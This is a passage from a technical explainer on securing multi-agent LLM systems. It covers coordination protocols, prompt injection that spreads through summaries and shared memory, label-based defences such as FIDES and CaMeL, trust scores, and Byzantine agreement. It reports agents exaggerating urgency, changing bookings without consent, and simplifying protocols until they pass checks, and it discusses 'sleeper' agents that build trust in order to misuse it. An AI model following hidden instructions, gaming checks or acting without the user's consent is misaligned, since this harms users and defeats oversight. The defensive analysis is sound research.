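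Their software, ZipperGen, stores messages, decisions and results in a database. When it restarts after a crash, it replays them and continues. The head of engineering can therefore answer a request for approval the next morning, even if the machine restarted overnight.

One example is a protocol in which two models decide whether a diagnosis such as sepsis fits a patient's notes. Each model first forms its own verdict. They then exchange verdicts, and if they disagree, they exchange reasons and reconsider. The first model controls the loop and tells the second after each round whether to continue. When they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds, the user gets either the agreed verdict or "unknown". The description shows that neither model knows the other's reasoning when it forms its first verdict. The number of rounds is limited because an ordinary function counts them. But the models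 can still agree on a wrong verdict, and a voting rule among more models would not prevent that either.

### Valid messages whose meaning drifts

Researchers were describing coordination separately from what each program does internally long before language models existed. In Linda, a system from 1985, programs put data into a shared "tuple space" and other programs retrieve it by its content, without either side knowing the other. In the actor model of 1973, each component is a closed unit that only reacts to the messages it receives. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) adopts the actor model's view of an agent but argues that the classical methods need changes because a language model's output is a random sample, its messages are free text without a guaranteed format, and their meaning can drift from one exchange to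 the next.

ZipperGen deals fairly well with the first two. Its deadlock proof covers every possible output, however unlikely, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that guarantees about random agents hold only on average. Formal languages for concurrent programs have long allowed a participant to choose freely. Declared types also fix the format, since a step declared to return yes or no must return one of the two.

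Drift in meaning is harder to prevent because it can happen even when every message has the right form. Suppose Ines's agent sends Viktor's the message "ready: yes" when the tests have passed. His agent takes it to mean that no customer is in the middle of a payment, and restarts checkout. The message has the right type, arrives in the right order and is true in the sense its sender intended, but customers lose their payments. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that classical theory treats a message as either wrong or not, whereas meaning can shift a little at each step without an obvious error at any of them.

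*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this with a chain of agents that turned product reports into advertisements. A language model compared each advertisement with its report and found severe drift, including changed and invented details, for every group of reports. Advertisements often exaggerate, so a chain of agents that passes on test results may well drift less.

One remedy is to test whether agents use a word in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) has agents judge the same events and certifies a term only if their disagreement about it stays below a limit. The agents then base decisions only on certified terms and repeat the test periodically. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations but by only 51% with fine-tuned language models. Where possible, it is safer to replace the word with something that ordinary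 code can measure. For example, Viktor's agent could ask the checkout service for the number of open payments and restart only when that number is zero.

### Whether following the protocol pays

Projection also assumes that participants want to follow the protocol. Viktor's agent, for example, might mark a routine task as urgent to move up the release queue. The label has the right type and comes at the right moment, so the protocol accepts it. Suppose both teams have routine tasks, and points measure how much each team gains from the queue (Ines's points come first):

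| | Viktor's agent is honest | Viktor's agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's agent is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ines's agent exaggerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, exaggerating brings one more point, but if both exaggerate, each team gets 2 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a team has to give the other t points for each urgent label. If the other agent is honest, an agent gets 3 by being honest and 4 − t by exaggerating. If the other agent exaggerates, it gets 1 + t by being honest and 2 by exaggerating, since the transfers cancel out. Honesty is therefore better in both cases if t is more than 1. With t = 2, an agent would still mark a real emergency as urgent if moving up the queue were worth, say, 5 points.

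*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a language of the same name that is designed to make such questions part of the protocol. The language adds three elements to a choreography. "Choose" marks a point where a participant decides freely, such as which label to use. "Values" names something a participant cares about, such as a short wait. "World" stands for facts that no participant controls, such as whether a task really is urgent. With these additions, every protocol corresponds to a formal game. The participants have to supply the numbers for how much each thing matters to them. "Values" leaves these out because Gopinathan and colleagues expect that no sensible agent would reveal its true preferences to the other side.

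Their example is the sale of a book. The buyer sends a title, the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or declines. Only the seller knows the quality of the book. To find out how each side should act, Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver with bounded rationality, which means that it reasons about the other side's reasoning only to a limited depth:

1. At depth zero, the buyer naively takes a high price as a strong sign of quality and becomes more willing to accept as the price rises.
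2. A seller who anticipates this asks a high price for every book.
3. A buyer who anticipates that seller still takes a high price as a sign of quality, but with less confidence. With each further level, the price makes less difference to whether the buyer accepts.

This resembles the "market for lemons", a result in economics about buyers who cannot judge quality. Suppose a good book is worth €20 to the buyer and a bad one €5, and both are equally common. If the buyer cannot infer quality from the price, a book is worth €12.50 to him on average. A seller who values her good book at €15 would then keep it, so the sale fails even though the protocol has no deadlock and the buyer would pay more if he could check the quality.

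Pact is at an early stage. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet formally defined its meaning or proved that the game matches the protocol. They plan to add an automatic check of whether agents benefit from being honest, which the shop would need for its queue. Gopinathan has also completed a project on verified coordination under ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

Experiments suggest that payoffs influence language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games of this type, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without further rules, all the models always chose the selfish option. Of the mechanisms then added, the most effective were contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do, and mediators, which act for everyone who delegates the decision to them. Playing repeatedly against the same partner also led to cooperation, but there was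 far less of it when the partners changed. The payment for urgent labels is a contract of this kind, and it works only if someone can collect it. The release service could do that for two teams in one company but not for strangers.

### What fixed rules cost

People use agents because agents can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, and a protocol that prescribes every step takes this ability away. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, measured the loss. They had a model write protocols for 48 simulated tasks, from shared programming to running a laboratory. A model checker, a program that tries out every possible order of events within set limits, then searched the protocols for deadlocks and similar errors. Agents running GPT-5 mini carried out the tasks under four arrangements:

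| Arrangement | All objectives met | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator performs all locking and messaging for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents follow the protocol from their prompts, and code rejects any message or lock it does not provide for | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Agents follow the protocol from their prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Agents coordinate in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Under the mediator, agents got stuck least often but finished only about half as many tasks as under the lighter check. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so the last few objectives often went unfinished. The lighter check let agents retry or work around failures, and stopped them only when they tried to use a channel or lock outside the protocol. It did not enforce the order of steps, which is why some deadlocks remained. Enforcement helped more with a weaker model. When Xia and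 colleagues switched to GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the two arrangements with enforcement and by 30 to 36 under the other two.

A strict rule interferes much less with an agent's work if it covers only one important step. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested an airline's rule that an agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. The software shows the model only the tools allowed at each point, so the tools for changing bookings appear only after the customer says yes. Simulated customers pushed back with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent that had the rule only in its prompt often gave in, changing bookings without a yes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. The restricted agent never changed a booking without a yes. It completed 22 tasks with GPT-4.1,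 compared with 20 for the ordinary agent, and 105 runs with Haiku, compared with 112. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The zero is unsurprising because the software and the measurement used the same test for a yes. That test only looks for the word, so "yes, but not that one" would pass. The small effect on completed tasks is more informative. In most of the runs that only the ordinary Haiku agent completed, the restricted agent transferred the customer to a human after the customer kept refusing to say yes. In one set of runs, the ordinary agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. A company that checked only the final booking would have missed these violations.

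Protocols can also leave the order of steps open. *Ahoy*, by Joshi, Singh and Chopra, uses a notation that specifies what a sender must know before sending each message, what the message settles, and what must still be unsettled. A seller can quote a price only after learning which item the buyer wants. "Accept" and "reject" both settle the buyer's response, so the buyer can send only one of them. The model can choose any message these rules allow. In small tests, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 bought goods and arranged their packing at the same time, under two protocols, and chose express delivery when the user was in a hurry. The tests show that the model can work within such rules, but it never proposed a forbidden message, so they don't show how well the software would block one.

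This is a reason for the shop to set the rules in advance for the approval, the release and the handover of the version number, and to let each agent choose how it diagnoses a fault or writes a correction.

### Agents that draft their own protocols

Fixed rules would limit flexibility less if agents could write a protocol for each new job, as ZipperGen allows. A model receives the task and a list of permitted actions, then writes a workflow in ZipperGen's language. The software checks the workflow, projects it and runs it, with the same guarantee against deadlock as for a workflow written by a person. Writing one workflow is much easier for the model than writing several matching programs.

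Bollig and colleagues asked language models to write a workflow that divided a small arithmetic task among three calculators. One version of the task contained a division by zero, and the instructions said that the whole result should then be 0. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the division to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per run and got nine right, and three other models never produced a valid workflow. Current models would probably do better, but GPT-4.1's wrong answers show that a protocol can be free of deadlocks and still do the wrong thing.

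Xia and colleagues found something similar on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol that passed the model checker on the first attempt in 30 of 48 cases. In the rest, it received the exact sequence of events that led to the error and corrected the protocol within four rounds. The model handled locks without difficulty but often made mistakes when messages could be repeated. For example, a coordinating agent would stop after the expected number of messages while another agent was still retrying. Agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with the corrected protocols, compared with 31.1% with the uncorrected ones. But when a protocol was too complex to check in time, the model sometimes simplified it until it passed, removing behaviour that the task required.

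Agents with different principals also have to agree on a protocol. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora, in which agents start in ordinary language and write down the format and meaning of a recurring exchange in a shared document. From this they generate fixed routines, so later exchanges need no model. The document is identified by a hash, a short code computed from its content, so both agents can tell that they hold the same text, though they may still interpret it differently. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) adds a joint test, in which both agents run their newly written code on agreed data before using it. The paper concedes that such negotiation is slow and depends on how well the models write code, and suggests that agents save and share the results.

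Samuele Marro, one of Agora's developers, has since moved on to working on contracts. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, he reports that agents that do not trust each other can negotiate useful agreements in seconds and turn them into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that neither side can change afterwards. He gives no failure rates. Such a contract could hold a deposit from the shop and pay it to the card processor if a refund is late. But the program can't detect whether the customer received the money, so both sides would first have to agree on whose report it should use. An agent may also draft terms that favour its own principal, so the other side would need to work out the payoffs before accepting.

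## Keeping one compromised agent from steering the others

A protocol can control who sends which message and when, but the receiving model still has to read the text. Suppose a customer's bug report contains a hidden instruction, and Ines's agent summarises the report for Viktor's. If the instruction survives in the summary, Viktor's agent receives a stranger's request that appears to come from a colleague. Neither the protocol nor the agent's token prevents this.

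Harmful text can also spread without being sent in a message. Agents often keep notes in a shared memory, and a false note can mislead an agent that starts work long after the note's author has stopped. Files can mislead agents in the same way. In AI Village, several agents came to believe that a contact list existed because of an empty file. Each time an agent summarises or rewrites text that came from outside, the result looks more like the agent's own work.

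Trust between agents makes this worse. An agent that treats other agents' messages as instructions will check them less than it checks a web page. It may also carry them out with permissions that the sender lacks, which makes it a confused deputy. One agent that reads outside text can therefore expose every agent that acts on its messages to attacks hidden in that text.

### Seven kinds of failure

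Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey subtitled "The Security of Multi Agent LLM Systems", reviewed 197 works and sorted the failures into seven classes:

| What fails | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|
| Containment | A false note keeps misleading agents after someone has shut down its author |
| Independence | Two reviewing agents agree only because both relied on the same false file |
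| Group decisions | One agent persuades the others to approve a bad release |
| Goals | Messages from other agents draw Viktor's agent away from the migration he authorised |
| Confidentiality | Order records reach the card processor's agent |
| Authority | Text from a bug report leads to a release that its writer could never have ordered |
| Availability | One agent's requests block everyone else's |

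Most of the research examines how harmful content spreads and how groups are manipulated, with little direct evidence on goals or availability. The studies also often leave unclear whether having several agents caused the failure. In 21 evaluations, the attack could also have worked against a single agent, but only six of these evaluations tested a single agent for comparison.

Existing defences control who may join and act, how agents influence one another, which behaviour counts as suspicious, or where data may go. According to Yang, Xu and colleagues, these defences share two weaknesses. Blocking one route may leave another open, and stopping an attack from spreading does not repair the damage it has already done. If Viktor's agent has written a false note, shutting down the agent leaves the note in place, along with any summaries other agents have made from it.

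### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what an agent may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In its basic form, the method has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, ordinary code attaches two labels. One states whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data.
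2. Whatever the model then produces gets the combined labels of everything in its context. A single untrusted item makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the result.
3. Before each tool call, an enforcement point compares the labels with the rule for that tool. A sensitive action, such as a release, requires a trusted context. A tool that sends data requires that all the recipients may read it.

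Suppose Ines asks her agent to answer a bug report on the shop's public bug page:

| Step | Is the context trusted? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ines gives the agent its task | Yes | Anyone |
| The agent reads the bug report | No | Anyone |
| The agent looks up the customer's order | No | The payments team |

If a hidden instruction now makes the agent try to post the order on the bug page, the enforcement point blocks the post because the public isn't allowed to read the order. If the instruction makes the agent try to publish a release, the enforcement point also blocks that, because untrusted text may have prompted the attempt. It can do both even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

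The second step is strict because a model's context may combine several sources (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026), and nobody can reliably tell which of them led to a particular output. The code therefore has to assume that all of them did.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads bug reports, the enforcement point will let through instructions in those reports.

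FIDES also covers only direct flows of data. If the agent calls one tool for customers with a refund dispute and another for everyone else, an outsider who can see the calls learns who has a dispute, even though no order data left the shop. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property for agents written in its programming language. This property also covers indirect flows, except for what an outsider can learn from whether the program finishes.

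### What labels cost

Under these rules, Ines's agent could not publish even a good correction after reading the bug report that prompted it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, reduces this problem by separating planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable. The planning model never receives the answer. An instruction hidden in the text can therefore change the variable's value, but it can't add a step to the program.

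However, CaMeL could not carry out a to-do list in an email, because its planning model has to foresee every step and may not read the text that the steps depend on. FIDES also hides restricted data in variables, but its planning model may open a variable and then works under tighter limits. Alternatively, a second model can answer a question about the variable in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker can only switch such an answer between yes and no, so a company can reasonably let it influence a sensitive action if the question is "Does this report concern refunds?" but not if it is "Should we release the new version?"

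Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with hidden instructions in the data. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every attack. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of rules, and using o1, it completed 16% more. With the rules off, the extra machinery alone lowered task completion by 6.3%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that agents with label-based defences can complete up to 30% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, but they consider this comparison unfair. The benchmark lets the unprotected agent take every sensitive action, whereas in practice companies often make such agents ask a person before each one. Labels can reduce these interruptions, because a person has to decide only when an action breaks a rule.

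Prudentia extends FIDES with a planning model that knows the rules. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten jobs, vouching for the email replaces ten separate approvals. The user then has to read the email carefully, because vouching for it would also approve a hidden eleventh job.

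### Labels lost between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. In their test, one agent fetched records from a database, an orchestrator summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. The planning models of the first two agents never saw the records. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Text from the database could therefore add a step to the third agent's program.

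They also prove that if any hierarchy of two or more agents has a tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can freely pass tool results to one another, some user request will cause this failure, even if every agent is secure by itself.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts:

```
message:    "Send the customer the answer provided."
variables:  customer = (from the order record)
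            answer   = (from the refund agent)
```

The receiving agent's planning model sees only the message. The interpreter refuses any request whose message depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on an extended version of AgentDojo and task success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks:

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
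|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Loss of task success, average of five models | None | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Loss of task success, average of the two strongest | None | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

Most of the overhead comes from CaMeL itself, and extending it to several agents adds little. CaMeL added little security for the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, because only 1.5% and 0% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against them without it. But these attacks did not adapt to the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL is therefore most worth using where an attacker has good reason to keep trying.

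The guarantee concerns which tool calls can happen, but untrusted data can still affect which of the alternatives in the planning model's program is chosen. The tests used no rules about who may read what, so they don't show how well multi-CaMeL prevents leaks through permitted calls. Its interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies, so a message that depends indirectly on untrusted data could get through.

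The proof doesn't cover Ines's and Viktor's agents, because it applies only to hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Extending the idea to them would require the repository and any shared memory to store labels with each item, so that an agent could not turn untrusted text into trusted text by saving it and reading it back. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave this to future work. Labels are even weaker between companies. *Agent libOS* (2026), which also uses labels, notes that it cannot control what a recipient does after delivery.

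Labels can describe the purpose of an action as well as the source of data, but a model usually has to assign purpose labels. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch harmful jobs that look harmless once several agents have divided them up. For example, one agent reads a password, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. A model helps to label each part, ordinary code carries the labels from agent to agent, and irreversible actions wait until the code has checked the whole path. Across four benchmarks, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When attackers disguised their requests, between 19% and 32% of attacks succeeded.

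These figures do not show that SafeFlow is worse than multi-CaMeL, because the tests used different attacks and counted success differently. But SafeFlow cannot offer the same kind of guarantee, because an attack that misleads the labelling model may pass every later check.

### The trust–vulnerability paradox

Labels don't reflect how well an agent has behaved. Some researchers want an agent's permissions to depend on its conduct, so that well-behaved agents get more freedom. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger as a trust–vulnerability paradox, in which trust helps agents work together but also makes them share too much.

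In one experiment, one agent held sensitive information and another needed a small part of it, such as a team's total payroll but not individual salaries. The experiment included 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, with the first agent's trust in the second set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. As trust increased, the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed too much rose from 12% to 42% to 50% with the model DeepSeek in one common framework, and from 5% to 22% to 71% with the small model Llama-3-8B. Unexpected or urgent requests led to more sharing than obvious impersonation did.

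The experiment is weaker evidence for the paradox than it appears from these numbers. The trust setting directly controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it added, so more sharing at higher settings was partly built in. The evidence for the benefit of trust is weaker still, because the three success rates that Xu and colleagues give for Llama are identical to its rates of sharing too much, and the chart they cite for task success shows sharing. The experiment does show that an agent's disclosures can depend heavily on a setting unrelated to what the task requires.

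At high trust, dividing the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama's sharing rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent that checked replies reduced it to 36%. Both still allowed far more sharing than a simple rule that withholds individual salaries.

### Permissions that follow conduct

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to prevent an agent from gaining dangerous permissions merely by being agreeable. The controller scores each agent on five layers: accuracy, conduct, keeping to its role, accountability to other agents, and compliance with the organisation's rules. It updates the scores after every interaction and withdraws a permission as soon as trust falls below that permission's threshold.

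Each score is a/(a + b), where a counts passed checks and b counts failed ones. Older checks gradually lose weight, and each failure counts ω times as much as a pass. An agent that passes a share ρ of its checks therefore settles at a score of

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks gets 0.75, and one that passes 30% gets 0.125.

Suppose Viktor's agent becomes unreliable but remains polite and cooperative. It now passes 30% of its accuracy checks, 93% of its conduct checks and 90% of the rest. Since good conduct is worth little in an agent that gets its facts wrong, the controller discounts the other four scores for poor accuracy. Suppose the discount has strength 0.5, so that each of these scores shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.5625:

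| Layer | Score | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Conduct | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Role | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Accountability | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Compliance | 0.75 | 0.42 |

A plain average of the original scores is 0.64, so a permission with a threshold of 0.55 would remain in force. The strict weakest-link rule instead takes the lowest discounted score, 0.125, and withdraws the permission. Nipu and colleagues use a slightly softer version, in which tₗ is the discounted score of layer l and αₗ is its weight:

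Φ = (Σ αₗ tₗᵖ)^(1/p), with p below zero.

The further p is below zero, the closer Φ comes to the lowest score. With equal weights and p = −6, Φ is 0.16, so the agent still loses the permission. Φ can provably exceed the lowest score only by a limited factor, 1.31 in this example, so good conduct cannot make up for a collapse in accuracy.

Honest agents can also lose permissions under this rule. An agent that passes 75% of its accuracy checks and 90% of the others would score 0.545 and narrowly lose the same permission. That might be right for an agent that pays refunds, but it would be a nuisance if the accuracy check were often wrong.

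### How quickly trust falls, and what it measures

Nipu and colleagues also prove a bound on how long revocation takes. After an agent's pass rate drops, its score approaches the new level geometrically, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In their simulation, when the pass rate on accuracy checks fell from 90% to 30%, the controller withdrew the permission after 3.1 steps on average.

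That speed depends on the settings. In the simulation, past evidence kept 98.5% of its weight at each step, so the counts of passes and failures took about 46 steps to move halfway to their new levels. An agent can lose the permission much sooner if it starts close to the threshold. With the discount used above, an agent with a long honest record would start at 0.67 and keep the permission for about 19 steps after it became unreliable, which could mean 19 wrong payments.

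The evidence so far comes from a numerical simulation of one agent, with no language model and no other agents. The simulation decided at random whether each check passed, and it represented the compromise by lowering the pass rate for accuracy. The results confirm that the formulas behave as the proofs predict, but they do not show that real checks would detect a compromised agent. Nipu and colleagues also assume that every layer has an informative check, but for refunds, the best check on accuracy may be an audit weeks later.

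An agent could therefore build up trust in order to misuse it. Nipu and colleagues consider a "sleeper" that behaves well until it has gained permissions, but their sleeper then starts failing its accuracy checks. An agent that stayed accurate and made one large fraudulent payment would keep its high scores until the payment had gone through. An honest agent with an excellent record can also turn harmful without any long-term plan, by reading a hidden instruction and following it in its next step, and its record gives little warning of that.

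Labels and scores thus protect against different things:

| | Labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action after a hidden instruction | Refused, if the labels are correct and a rule covers the action | Usually allowed |
| An agent that grows unreliable while using only trusted data | Still allowed to act | Loses permissions, if the checks detect its errors |
| Main cost for honest agents | They may do less after reading outside text | They can lose permissions through imperfect checks |

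The shop would be safest using scores only to remove permissions. An agent should never be able to use a good record to exceed what its principal delegated to it or to bypass a label-based refusal.

### Separate tenants and hard limits

An agent with a good record may still do damage if its data is mislabelled. Simpler measures can limit that damage and don't require judging the agent or the text it has read.

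One such measure is to isolate tenants, the teams or customers that share a system but should not affect one another. The shop could give the payments and platform teams separate agent memories, credentials and sandboxes, so that a false note in one team's memory would not appear in the other's. The two teams would still share deploy.yaml and the release service, and text could pass between their agents through either. Isolation also leaves open any channel a sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that allows email, which a compromised agent can still use to send out secrets. Isolation therefore reduces the number of places that need labels but does not replace labels.

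Limits on rate and spending cap the damage directly. A common method lets an agent make up to B calls at once and then restores its allowance at r calls an hour, so that in t hours it can make at most

B + r × t calls.

If the refund agent can pay five refunds at once and ten more each hour, with a maximum of €60 per refund, an attacker who controls it for two hours can take at most 25 × €60 = €1,500. A daily spending cap of €600 would reduce the maximum loss to that amount. These limits hold whatever the model does, as long as every payment, including those by sub-agents, passes through the same counter.

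Such limits protect money better than secrets, because a single message can contain thousands of order records. The shop would need to limit both how many records an agent may read and how many messages it may send. Each tenant also needs its own allowance of paid requests, so that a compromised agent cannot stop the other team's work. Yang, Xu and colleagues found little evidence on how well real systems withstand such attacks.

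## Group decisions and responsibility for checking

Spending limits cap what a compromised agent can take, but they don't stop it from approving a bad release. A company could require several agents to approve each important action, so that one faulty agent cannot decide alone. This works only if the honest agents can still agree when the faulty one lies to them, and if they don't all make the same mistake. Somebody also has to check the finished result, which a team of agents may fail to do.

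### Agreement when one participant lies

Suppose the shop runs its release service on several machines so that the service survives if one fails. All the machines must keep the same releases in the same order. An attacker who controls one machine could make it tell a second machine that Ines's release comes next and a third that Viktor's does. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may behave arbitrarily and tell different parties different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes it through a story about generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger.

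If messages carry no signatures, three machines cannot tolerate even one such fault. Suppose machine A has to tell B and C whose release goes next. B receives "Ines" from A, but C reports that A sent it "Viktor". B cannot tell whether C misreported A's message or A sent two different ones, because B receives the same messages in both cases. B must follow A if A is not faulty, so it always has to follow what A sent it directly. The same applies to C, so if A is the faulty machine, B puts Ines's release next and C puts Viktor's.

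The argument extends to larger groups. If 3f machines could tolerate f faults, then three machines could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Tolerating f arbitrary faults therefore takes at least 3f + 1 participants. With four machines, the honest ones can agree as follows:

1. A announces a release to B, C and D.
2. B, C and D each tell the other two what A said.
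3. Each of them takes the majority of the three values it now has, or a default that they fixed in advance if there is no majority.

If D is the liar, B has "Ines" from A, "Ines" from C and perhaps "Viktor" from D, so B correctly follows A. If A is the liar, then B, C and D honestly pass on what they heard, so all three hold the same three values and reach the same result.

The method assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Under these assumptions, unforgeable signatures allow the group to tolerate any number of liars, because a liar can no longer misquote another machine. On the internet, however, a receiver can't tell a slow machine from a silent one. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for such networks, which needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f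 faulty ones, even with signatures. Of n machines, the f faulty ones may never answer, so the others have to proceed after n − f replies. But the machines that haven't answered may only be slow, in which case f of the replies may come from faulty machines. The other n − 2f replies must outnumber those f, so n must be more than 3f.

In this protocol, a decision becomes final once a quorum of 2f + 1 machines has confirmed it. Any two quorums have at least

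2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

machines in common. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one honest machine belongs to both quorums, and it will not confirm two different releases for the same place in the list. For one fault, the possible arrangements compare like this:

| | Three machines, two must confirm | Four machines, three must confirm | Four machines, all must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
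| Machines that two quorums share | At least one, which may be the liar | At least two, so at least one is honest | All four |
| Can the others decide if the liar stays silent? | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose D is the liar, and A, B and D confirm Ines's release as number 17. Viktor's release would also need three confirmations to become number 17. C and D might confirm it, but the third confirmation would have to come from A or B, and both have already confirmed Ines's release.

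This protection can add little delay. Castro and Liskov built a file system on their protocol that was only 3% slower than the ordinary version. But the protocol requires every machine to produce the same result from the same input, which a language model generally does not do. Agents can therefore send requests to such a service but can't easily serve as the machines that run it. The protocol also doesn't check whether requests make sense. If an agent with permission to write to deploy.yaml writes nonsense, all the non-faulty machines will store it.

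### Agreement on a correct answer

Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to follow the same plan, and wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They left the second condition informal because formalizing it would require defining a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors can change the outcome of a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option can be called bad. That may be true of a decision to attack or retreat, but a refund rule is either right or wrong, and honest agents can unanimously approve a wrong one.

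In some language-model systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the group may then accept a weak answer from the leader even when other agents have better ones. It proposes instead that several evaluators score all the answers and that their scores be combined with a geometric median, a type of average that a minority of false scores cannot move far. This method requires a majority of evaluators to be honest, and the honest evaluators must still be able to recognise a good answer.

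Small language models often fail even to agree on an arbitrary number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50 and asked them to settle on one of these. No agent preferred any number and none was faulty, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Agents that really were malicious mostly prevented agreement (a loss of liveness) and rarely led the group to a wrong result (a loss of safety). Both models were small, and the larger one succeeded about four times as often as the other, so the strongest current models would probably do much better.

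Ordinary code can screen the numbers that agents receive, so that the agents don't have to. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, alongside a growing number of faulty ones. The honest agents often failed to agree, even when there were few enough faulty agents for a suitable algorithm to succeed. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the f lowest and f highest numbers before an agent sees them, where f is the largest number of faulty agents expected. If a faulty number survives the filter, at most f − 1 of the numbers removed at each end came from other faulty agents, so at least one at each end is honest and the surviving number lies between two honest ones.

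With the filter, the agents agreed in almost every run. It also worked when f was set too high, which matters because a company rarely knows how many of its agents are faulty. The test was easy because the faulty agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. The method also needs values that can be ordered from lowest to highest, and release plans can't be. The shop could therefore use such a filter for estimates, such as how many machines a service needs, but not to choose between two designs.

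### Voters who make the same mistakes

The usual argument for asking several agents assumes that they err independently. If five voters each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least three of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

If five agents each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs in about 0.86% of cases. If they always err together, the majority errs in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent, so the other four votes add cost without reducing errors.

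Language models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so using more accurate models does not necessarily make a panel more accurate.

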